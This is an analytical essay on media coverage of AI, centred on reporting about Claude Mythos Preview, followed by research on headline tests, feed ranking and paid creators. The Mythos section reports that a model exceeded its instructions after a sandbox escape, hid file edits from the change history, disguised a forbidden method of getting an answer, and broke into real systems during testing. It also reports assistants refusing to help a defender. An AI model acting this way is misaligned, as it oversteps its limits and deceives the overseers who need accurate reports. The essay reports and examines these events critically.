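The industry's claims need checking, and many of the favorable studies were weak. Becker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which AI made programmers 56% faster, but the task was to build a very basic web server, which probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Other studies counted lines of code or completed changes. Those numbers can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write longer code or people may split one change into several.

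METR's finding that programmers misjudged their own speed remains valuable even when newer models are released. It is a reason to distrust any survey in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them. It also weakens Wiblin's argument that widespread personal use of chatbots at work must be making companies more productive.

Good trials are also scarce. *Vibe Coding* identifies METR's trial as the first independent randomized trial among the studies it reviewed. In medicine, according to *Frontier Lag*, a review by Chen and colleagues found 19 randomized trials that followed participants forward in time among 4,609 articles testing language models. If reporters ignored every trial whose models were no longer the best, they would have almost no trials to report and would be left with the results that companies publish on launch day.

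This defense works best for METR, which ran a controlled experiment and published an awkward result along with its limitations. It works less well for Apple's paper, whose title went beyond its evidence, and hardly at all for the MIT report, which had no control group and a headline number that contradicted its own data.

A reporter can cover an older result fairly by using the past tense and naming the model. "Experienced programmers were slower with the AI tools of early 2025" is about as short as "AI slows programmers down", and it will still be true in ten years. Researchers could make this easier. Gringras and Salahshoor want every paper to state the exact version tested, whether its reasoning mode was on, and how far the conclusions are meant to apply. They think this would take about two sentences.

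Better reporting would not give universities access to better models. Testing the strongest systems is expensive, and *Frontier Lag* warns that independent academics may be left with older or free versions if research grants don't cover the cost. Most tests of the best models would then come from a few well-funded laboratories with close ties to the industry.

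## One case in full: the coverage of Claude Mythos Preview

Within about a week of Anthropic launching Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, coverage of the model included promotion, alarm and dismissal. Some outlets described an AI that had escaped its confinement, others a clever sales pitch, and others a model whose best results cheap rivals could reproduce. Outsiders have since tested it, and Anthropic has released a successor to the public, so there is now evidence to check these accounts against.

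### The March leak

The public first heard of Mythos by accident. On March 26, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company also warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond.

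The leak appears to have been a mistake rather than a stunt staged for attention. The store also held plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and a file about an employee's parental leave. Anthropic blamed human error, and security professionals told Fortune that the company's publishing software makes files public unless someone changes a setting.

The draft was written as launch copy, with headings and a publication date, and its claims reached readers 12 days before the system card did. Fortune attributed the superlatives to Anthropic but had no test results to check them against. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the draft that differed only in the model's name, so Anthropic had apparently decided what to claim about the model before choosing its name.

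The draft also mentioned that the model was expensive to run. That is a dull reason for a limited release, and Anthropic left it out of its explanation in the system card.

### The restricted release

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the general public. Instead, selected partners in a program called Project Glasswing would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. In the card, Anthropic attributed the decision largely to the model's hacking skills, which included finding "zero-days" (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about).

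Journalists often shortened this to the claim that the model was too dangerous or too powerful to release. Anthropic's stated position was milder. It noted that its standing risk policy had not required it to withhold the model, and it judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would probably stay low even if everyone could use the model.

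In the launch post, Anthropic's security researchers reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The researchers said that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws, but a casual reader might still conclude that the model could break into an ordinary person's browser.

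Details in the card weaken that reading. Anthropic ran the test on part of Firefox without the browser's main protections, and gave the model a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. Almost every successful attack used the same two flaws. The comparison between the models is still informative because Mythos Preview also did better than Opus 4.6 when the testers removed those two flaws.

In the early weeks of internal use, Anthropic's own staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what staff had thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. If staff with weeks of access overestimated the model, reporters with a few hours were likely to do so too.

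### The charge of marketing

Several outlets quoted Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, for a skeptical view. The institute's list of press appearances includes four articles from April to June that quote her on Mythos: two in The Guardian, one in The Observer and one from the BBC. On April 12 The Guardian wrote of Anthropic's "bid to win the AI publicity war" and quoted Khlaaf calling Mythos "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business".

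Khlaaf also questioned the evidence, pointing out in The Observer that Anthropic had not compared Mythos Preview with existing automated security tools or said how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. Without this information, readers couldn't tell how much human work went into the thousands of zero-days Anthropic had announced, or whether cheaper tools would have found many of them.

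Khlaaf also objected that the restricted release kept independent experts from evaluating the claims. The objection was fair on launch day, when the company had chosen both the partners and the published examples.

Glasswing also had commercial value for Anthropic. Stanislav Fort noted in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Fort works at AISLE, a security company with a rival system for finding software flaws. The credits paid for useful security work, but they also introduced large organizations to an expensive product.

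The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a broader version of the charge, close to the later meaning of criti-hype. It argued that executives call AI dangerous because this helps them hold off regulation, an argument that events in June later tested.

### The email in the park

The most colorful story came from a test that takes up one paragraph of the card. A simulated user told an earlier version of the model to try to escape a "sandbox", a sealed-off test computer, and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

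Anthropic explained the extent of the escape in a footnote. The sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy elsewhere. The model had not shown that it could reach those weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems. It had therefore gained internet access, but not the ability to operate independently of the company.

According to another footnote, one sentence long, the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email "while eating a sandwich in a park".

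Futurism used the footnote about the sandwich as the subheading of its story, Landymore's *Anthropic Warns That "Reckless" Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*. The article kept several important qualifiers, including that the model was instructed to escape and that it was an earlier version. But it left out the footnote about the weights. It also compared the escape with an older test in which a version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive, and said that Mythos Preview, unlike ChatGPT, had succeeded in reaching the internet. A reader could easily conclude that Mythos had copied itself out of the company, a mistake the missing footnote would have corrected.

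Fanatical Futurist (2026) ran a nearly identical account, including the sandwich. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Powerful AI Model Broke Out Of Its Digital Cage* also put the sandwich in the headline, and described the model as "bragging" to the researcher. The article's opening sentence said the model "defied security parameters", although the tester had told it to get past them.

An account on the Chinese portal NetEase contradicted the card. After describing the escape and the email, it added, "No one told it to do this." But the message was part of the task. The sandwich footnote may have contributed to this mistake, because "unexpected email" on its own sounds like an email that nobody had requested. The researcher presumably just didn't expect it to arrive during lunch.

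Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos* appears to have garbled the anecdote into a different event, in which Mythos emailed a real park's office to reserve space for a user. The same list describes the sandbox escape correctly and presents it as a separate incident.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) more subtly changed the reason for the restriction. Its headline continued "so the company won't release it", but Anthropic restricted the model mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. Although the escape also required hacking, the headline suggests that the danger is an AI escaping confinement. Anthropic was more worried about what criminals might do with one that follows instructions.

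An accurate account could be short. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, wrote that "an earlier version" was "instructed to circumvent" the sandbox's restrictions. The entry's title was about the posts on public websites, which nobody had requested.

### What the model did without instructions

Skeptics responded to the escape story by saying that the model had done as it was told. theaicommons wrote in *The Anthropic scam?* that Mythos "did exactly what it was asked to do — and a little more". That corrects NetEase's error, but "a little more" glosses over what concerned Anthropic, which was that the model also published details of how it escaped. The instruction to escape doesn't excuse that.

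The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* took the unrequested behavior more seriously. It asked what a very capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and "imperfectly enforced constraints". That is a more useful question than whether Mythos broke out, because companies give their models difficult goals every day.

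The card contains better evidence on this question than the escape, drawn from ordinary work inside Anthropic. An earlier version of the model posted a colleague's internal material publicly, against that person's wishes. When asked to stop one test on a shared server, it shut down everyone's similar tests, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it obtained an answer by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its final answer shouldn't look too accurate. It also edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history.

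These events were rare. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, and the model tried to conceal its actions in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. The most severe incidents all involved earlier versions, and the company found no clear cover-ups by the final version. It concluded that the model had been trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

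Anthropic also admitted that it had not known how risky the earlier versions were when its staff began using them. For the first time, it had spent 24 hours checking a model's behavior before allowing wide internal use, but the most concerning behavior emerged only after the check. This reflects worse on Anthropic's safeguards than the escape does, because the escape happened in a test where researchers were looking for dangerous behavior.

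Landymore noticed an apparent contradiction in the card, which calls Mythos Preview both the "best-aligned" model Anthropic had released and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Landymore quoted both claims and treated them as image-making, but left out the explanation. The comparison is reasonable, though it also lets the company present a greater risk as a sign of a better product.

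### The claim that small models found the same flaws

Fort published the most influential technical challenge within two days of the launch. Fort took flaws that Anthropic had featured in its announcement, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. A subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder for them. One model recovered the full reasoning, while another confidently called the code robust.

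Skeptics soon turned this into the claim that small models had found the same flaws as Mythos. In a Hacker News discussion posted by dominicq, one commenter made that claim. Another replied that the models had only recognized a flaw "when presented with it", which was a "wildly different problem". Recognizing a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than searching a whole codebase for one.

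Fort had included this qualifier, writing that the experiments did not show that open models could find the flaw and turn it into an attack on their own. But he led the summary with the cheap models' success and wrote that a company's advantage lay in "the system, not the model". That claim favors AISLE, which builds such a system and can run it on many companies' models.

Fort also answered the objection about isolated code, arguing that small models are cheap enough for a company to run on every part of a program instead of guessing where to look. Fort compared this to hiring "a thousand adequate detectives" rather than one brilliant one.

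The problem is false alarms. After publication, a reader gave one of the small models the corrected FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models on the corrected code three times each and published the results. The models were wrong in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one was right every time.

Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 10,000 sections, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags two-thirds of the sound sections would produce about 6,670 reports, and only one in 667 would be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would produce about 110 reports, and one in 11 would be real. Two-thirds may be too pessimistic, because code that someone has just repaired is probably harder to judge than ordinary code. Fort thinks a good system can filter out the errors, but the results would then depend heavily on the filter,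 and showing that a cheap model can recognize a flaw is little evidence of how well the filter performs.

AISLE soon tried the harder task of finding the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanner using small models detected it repeatedly, and also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside security blogger, clearbluejar, then ran the scanner on about 50 files with two downloadable models. Both appeared to miss the flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that result. The claim about cheap scanning is now stronger than it was in Fort's original post, but less dependable than the announcement suggests.

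In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort also counted the credits on the eight security advisories FreeBSD published in April. Three went to AISLE and three to an Anthropic researcher using Claude. The count is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't alone in finding flaws, but it compares two teams of people and software over one month. It doesn't show that small models match large ones, because AISLE uses a range of models, which Fort had said included Anthropic's.

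The dismissive version of the story also blurs the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Fort conceded that Anthropic's most impressive results involved building attacks. When Fort described to the small models an obstacle that Mythos had overcome in the FreeBSD attack, none reached the same solution. Several proposed alternatives, which Fort did not test. Defenders may seldom need working attacks, but Anthropic restricted the model partly because it could build them.

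Fort's argument weakens the case that Mythos was unique, but it would not be reassuring even if it were entirely correct, because it strengthens the case that software was in danger. If anyone can find serious flaws with a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens, criminals can too, and withholding Mythos would have protected people less than Anthropic suggested.

### The release of Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Many people knew it as Mythos with guardrails, and Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* described it similarly. To people who remembered the "too dangerous" headlines, the release looked like proof that the April warnings had been a bluff. It also fitted the "scare, hype, release" routine that Gary Marcus had described.

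The proof is weaker than it looks. According to the June system card, Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, so it had not simply released the one it withheld in April. Anthropic had also said in the April card that it would use what it learned to prepare safeguards for later models, and planned to block the most dangerous hacking requests in models for general use. Readers of that card would have expected a public release with restrictions, even though the "too dangerous" headlines suggested there would be no release at all.

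Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked Claude Opus and Fable to help with its defense. Both refused because their guardrails treated studying an attack like launching one, so Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. The refusals are poor publicity for Anthropic's product, but they are evidence that its restrictions had real effects and were not just marketing.

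The US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable within days of its release, citing cybersecurity concerns, and the model did not return until July 1. If Anthropic hoped that talk of danger would keep regulators away, as the Montreal institute's argument implies, the plan failed. But the suspension doesn't show that the danger was real, because officials may have been reacting to the same claims as everyone else.

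Users often described Fable in stronger terms than the evidence supported. Stratechery, one of the most widely read technology newsletters, said that Fable made other leading models "feel small and dumb". This was an accurate report of one user's impression, which the newsletter presented as based on limited experience, but it wasn't a measurement of Fable's capabilities.

### Outside tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute was among the first outsiders to publish measurements. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* appeared about a week after the launch. The law firm Stephenson Harwood noted that the institute had run the same kinds of tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview fairly with earlier models.

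Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

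These results support the claim of a step up and count against the strongest version of Fort's argument. The institute gave different models the same task, and the newer model got further. A good system may matter more than the model for finding flaws in a particular program, but the model clearly made a difference in a long attack.

The test results also came with qualifiers. The testers had directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected companies, but it couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

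Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took the report as support for Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at identifying security flaws. The support is only partial because the institute measured success at set exercises and simulated attacks. Its results didn't confirm the thousands of zero-days or provide the false-alarm rate that Khlaaf had asked for. They partly answered the complaint that no independent expert could examine the model, although the institute could examine it only because Anthropic had given it access.

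A month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quoted the institute's results, which included tests on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, built around industrial equipment.

| Simulated attack | April version | Newer version, May |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
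| Cooling Tower (industrial site) | Never completed | 3 of 10 attempts |

The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck, since a true success rate of 45% could produce either result. The first completion of Cooling Tower is more notable. However, the model failed in April because it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems and never reached the industrial equipment, so that failure wasn't evidence that such equipment was safe.

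The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the model had cleared all of the institute's attack simulations. This is true, but there were only two, and the model failed one of them in seven out of ten attempts. Someone who saw only the headline would probably assume that there were more simulations and that the model succeeded more often.

The same article gives better evidence of the pace of progress. In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded the faster trend, though the institute didn't know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

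Anthropic's leaked draft only partly holds up against this record. Its warning of a coming wave of similar models was right, and within two months of the leak a rival's model had also beaten the trend. The boast that Mythos was far ahead of every other model may have been true in March, but the rival's model meant it didn't stay true for long. A story that repeated the boast in the summer would have been promotion, even if it quoted the draft word for word.

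The best evidence that the flaws are real comes from people with no reason to flatter Anthropic. FreeBSD's maintainers issued advisories for flaws that an Anthropic researcher reported, and Fort, a competitor, wrote that the kind of results Anthropic described "are real". A few confirmed flaws don't prove that there are thousands, but they do show that Anthropic didn't invent them all.

### The incidents nobody noticed in April

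The alarming stories of April were about a model that reached the internet from a test. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests and in July discovered that its models had done something more serious. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and an internal research model) had broken into systems belonging to three real organizations.

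The models were looking for hidden information in what should have been a closed exercise, but the test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake, so they had not escaped from anything. According to Anthropic, they ran without the safeguards it uses in public products. Nolan (2026) reported that the company considered the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description suits Anthropic, since a test's configuration is easier to fix than a model's behavior, but it fits the known facts better than a story about AI breaking free.

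The April coverage was therefore right that hacking tests could spill into the real world, but it misjudged how. The earliest of these break-ins also happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July, so reporters could not have known about them. But they could have read in the April card that Anthropic's checks had missed the model's most concerning behavior, and asked what else the company might be missing.

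## What headlines, feeds and creator payments reward

Two outlets put the researcher's sandwich in the headline or subheading of their stories about Claude Mythos Preview, presumably because editors expected it to attract readers. Publishers can test such guesses by showing different headlines to different people and counting clicks. Platforms measure every post in similar ways, and some sponsors pay creators by the click. Most research on what attracts attention concerns politics, health or general news rather than AI, so it is only indirect evidence about how AI stories spread.

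### Headline tests

In a headline test, a publisher writes several headlines for one story and shows each visitor one at random. Random assignment should make the groups of visitors alike, so a large difference in clicks probably comes from the wording. The usual measure is the click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the headline appeared.

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 to spread stories about social causes, built its business on such tests. *When curiosity gaps backfire* puts the site's 2014 audience at about 50 million people a month. One of its first successes was a video whose original caption gave only the speaker's name and his subject, family. The founders renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and it drew 17 million views. Editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story before choosing a few to test.

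Researchers can now use the records of Upworthy's headline tests from 2013 to 2015. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 53,699 headlines from 12,448 experiments, filtered from an initial 22,743 experiments. Software counted the positive and negative words in each headline, and the researchers compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

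The 2.3% is a relative increase, so the effect on any one headline is small. The average click-through rate was 1.39%, so a headline shown a million times would get 13,900 clicks. One more negative word would add about 320 clicks, or one for every 3,100 or so times the headline appeared.

Small gains add up for a large publisher. Suppose a site publishes 20 stories a day, shows each headline a million times and adds one negative word to each headline. It would gain about 2.3 million clicks a year. That is only a 2.3% increase, but it is worth having if the site sells advertising.

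An editor could not have seen the effect of a negative word in a single Upworthy test. The average headline in the analysis got about 52 clicks, so a negative word would have added about one click, while chance alone could easily change the count by seven. But an editor who ran thousands of tests and always kept the winner would probably come to use more negative wording without intending to.

The whole headline matters far more than any single word in it. Robertson and colleagues give an example of two headlines for the same story. One began "IMAGINE: You're Raped At Your Job" and had a click-through rate of 0.92%. The other asked readers who supported the troops to give up 12 minutes and had a rate of 0.21%, or 7,100 fewer clicks per million views. The more successful headline contained a negative word, but it also described a specific event and put the reader in it, as Shibu's headline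 about Claude blackmailing "you" did.

The software sometimes misclassified words. It counted "kind" as positive in "kind of important", and the second most common positive word was "pretty", which often means "fairly". But two other word lists gave similar results, so the main finding doesn't depend on one dictionary's mistakes.

### Fear, failure and accuracy

The Upworthy results fit poorly with the idea that frightening headlines attract more clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* also tested words expressing anger, fear and sadness, all of which the researchers expected to increase clicks. Sadness did, but fear slightly reduced them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". If the same pattern held for AI, a headline about a chatbot's mistakes might get more clicks than one about its dangers, which would favor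 dismissive coverage over alarming coverage.

Applying evidence from Upworthy to AI news is speculative. Upworthy's readers liked stories about social causes, and readers in 2026 may respond differently to news about AI. Upworthy's headlines also became less effective as the style grew familiar, and Facebook later changed its feed to show fewer such headlines.

Clicks also don't measure accuracy, and a more negative headline is sometimes more accurate. Android Central's headline about GPT-6 Astra, for example, would have been more accurate with a less reassuring ending.

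One AI example suggests that a frightening word in a title can greatly increase a video's audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a video by Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel, Species, has more than 300,000 subscribers, about Anthropic's blackmail experiments. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper. It then reached 10 million views.

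If the new word caused even a small part of that rise, its effect was far greater than 2.3%. But this is Spartz's own account of one video, and YouTube didn't show the two titles to random groups of viewers at the same time. The video might have become popular later anyway. Even so, a creator who has such an experience learns to look through a long document for its most frightening detail and put it first.

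Headlines can also change how imminent a danger seems. In 2023, many scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no date or probability. Morris writes that some signatories may only have wanted to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, while headlines implied that experts thought extinction might be near. This shows how a qualifier can be lost, though it doesn't show that suggesting a nearer danger attracted more readers.

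### How a feed ranks posts

Readers find many headlines through social media, where what they see often depends on engagement ranking. Engagement ranking orders a feed by the clicks, replies and shares each post is predicted to get.

When someone opens a social media app, the platform gathers recent posts from accounts they follow and usually some from strangers. A model then estimates how likely that person is to react to each post in various ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. The platform combines the predictions into a score, puts the highest-scoring posts first, and uses people's reactions to improve its next predictions.

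The way a platform scores posts can favor an exaggerated claim. Suppose it gives one point for a like, two for a repost and ten for a reply, and multiplies each by its predicted probability.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful account of a safety test | 4% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.08 |
| Exaggerated account of the same test | 3% | 1% | 1% | 0.15 |

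Fewer people like the exaggerated post, but it scores almost twice as high because more people reply to it. Some of those replies may be corrections, which raise the score as much as any other reply unless the platform analyzes what replies say or predicts complaints separately.

### What people share

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues found that social media messages were shared about 20% more for each "moral-emotional" word they contained, meaning a word such as "shameful" that expresses both a feeling and a moral judgment. The increases compound, so three such words would predict about 73% more shares. The study covered 563,312 messages about three divisive moral and political issues, none of them AI.

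The effect was stronger within liberal and conservative networks than between them, according to the passage Mark Pack quotes from the paper. If debates about AI work the same way, a critic can gain shares without persuading anyone new by condemning AI companies to people who already despise them, and a safety advocate can do the same among people who already fear them.

Brady's result is a correlation. Milli and colleagues note that attempts to replicate this kind of finding have had mixed results, and that the earlier studies didn't account for whom people follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will share angry posts even if the platform shows everything in chronological order.

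Moral language seems to encourage sharing more than clicking. In the Upworthy experiments, headlines with more moral words got fewer clicks. A plausible reason is that sharing a story shows other people your views, while clicking is private. A newsroom that writes headlines to be shared may therefore produce more accusations than one that writes them to be clicked.

Whether positive or negative language spreads further also depends on the subject. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* examined tweets that mentioned research papers about COVID-19. Each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, and negative words made no clear difference. By contrast, *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* found that tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, got more retweets the more negative they were, while positive language made no difference.

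AI is both a scientific and a political subject, so both results could apply to it. Kevin Weil's mistaken post about ten Erdős problems was cheerful news about research, the sort of message that did well in the COVID-19 study. A post about AI companies endangering the public is closer to the political tweets. People might therefore be more likely to share promotional posts about AI research and alarming posts about AI politics, but neither study tested posts about AI.

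Some evidence about science on social media is encouraging. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared 20.9 million papers from 2012 to 2019 with those discussed online and in the news. Twitter users mentioned 27.5% of the papers, and mainstream outlets covered 3.3%. Both favored novel papers and highly cited papers. Most of the tweets were neutral in tone, and about 477,000 of the people posting were scientists.

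Yang and colleagues mainly measured which papers people mentioned, not whether they described them correctly, so their result is compatible with Wührl and colleagues' finding that tweets often state results too generally. People may choose important research well but leave out its qualifiers. Citations are also a weak guide to the quality of the tests in AI system cards, which many people discuss because the model is famous.

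### A ranked feed against a chronological one

Milli and colleagues tried to separate the effect of Twitter's engagement ranking from users' own choices. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about them, including whether they wanted to see more tweets like these.

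The table shows the difference between the ranked and the chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Judged by the participants | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anxiety expressed, all tweets | +0.23 |
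| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's engagement ranking showed users angrier tweets than they would have seen based only on the accounts they followed, and when the tweets were about politics, users liked its selections less. Twitter's own experiments had found that this kind of ranking kept people on the site longer. People can evidently spend time on posts they would rather not see, so a platform that measures only time spent will misjudge what they want.

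Milli and colleagues also reordered the tweets so that the ones each user wanted to see came first. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards users' opponents stayed about the same. If AI feeds worked this way, someone who thinks AI is a con might get a calmer feed that never mentioned a successful test. The result is tentative because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to reorder.

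The study didn't concern AI or check whether any tweet was true. An angry post about OpenAI's security lapses could be more accurate than a calm one that repeated the company's launch publicity. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study covered one brief period on one platform.

### What users choose for themselves

Other research places more of the responsibility on users. Milli and colleagues review studies which found that viewers often reached extreme political channels on YouTube through subscriptions and links from other sites. These studies challenged an earlier, common belief that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to such channels step by step. Viewers of channels about AI doom or AI failure may also have gone looking for them.

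Results also depend on the outcome measured, since a feed may briefly change users' moods without changing their opinions over the following months. Milli and colleagues found that users felt worse about their political opponents just after reading the ranked tweets. But large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which measured users' attitudes between two weeks and three months after the start, found that the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

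Those experiments don't rule out that ranking affects what people post. They changed what some users saw, but the people writing the posts still faced the same incentives. If writers have learned that anger brings replies, even a chronological feed will contain more anger than it otherwise would. Users also tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them, so over time it becomes hard to tell which accounts they would have followed without it.

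### How creators earn money

For people who post for a living, attention is income. Creators earn it from platforms, audiences and sponsors, and each pays for something different.

A platform that shares its advertising revenue pays more for posts that more people watch, whatever draws them. If replies count towards the payment, a post that hundreds of experts correct may earn more than one they accept without replying. Spartz has moved from covering industry developments towards stories about how superhuman AI might take over the world, and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

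Subscribers pay for a writer they want to keep reading, which rewards consistency, as with the skeptics' newsletters. A subscription writer's income depends less on any single post than an ad-funded creator's does, so the subscription writer has less reason to exaggerate a headline.

The largest reported payments to creators who cover AI come from companies that want their products promoted. Entrepreneur's *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*, which relays CNBC's reporting, says that creators promoting AI tools may also get early access, travel and event invitations. AJ Eckstein, who runs an agency that connects brands with creators, said some of the bigger companies "have so much money to spend that they don't care to negotiate".

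Microsoft has recruited influencers to promote its Copilot chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, thought the company was getting more for its money from influencers than from traditional media. Mehdi gave no figures, and neither he nor the influencers would reveal the fees. A sponsored demonstration can be accurate and still mislead, because the sponsor has little reason to pay for a video in which the chatbot fails. A creator who depends on early access also has the same reason to stay friendly as a reporter at a launch briefing.

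### Paid campaigns about AI

Groups on both sides of the argument over AI regulation also pay creators. Two of the main sources on payments from the industry side come from the industry's critics. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) is a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, and reprints parts of Taylor Lorenz's investigation for WIRED. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* appeared in Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article is the main source on payments from the safety groups.

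| Who organized it | What creators posted about | Reported money | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI, backed by industry donors | Why the US must beat China in AI | $5,000 offered per TikTok video | Two creators labeled posts as ads but named no sponsor |
| Urban Legend, a marketing firm | Mostly defenses of the industry or chip sales, and attacks on "woke" AI companies | A fee per click or other action, amount unknown | Mostly none; one post mentioned Build American AI |
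| ControlAI, a safety group | The danger of AI that humans can't control | Not reported | Labels on videos not reported |
| Future of Life Institute, a safety group | AI safety, in 30 projects | A planned $100,000 a month | Labels on videos not reported |

The sums don't show which side spends more, because Build American AI's is a price per video and the Future of Life Institute's is a monthly budget. At that price, the institute's monthly budget would buy 20 videos, and the largest fee Entrepreneur reported for promoting a product would buy 120.

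**Build American AI** is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund that wants lighter regulation of AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for national rather than state rules. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, the group had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. Leading the Future's donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife.

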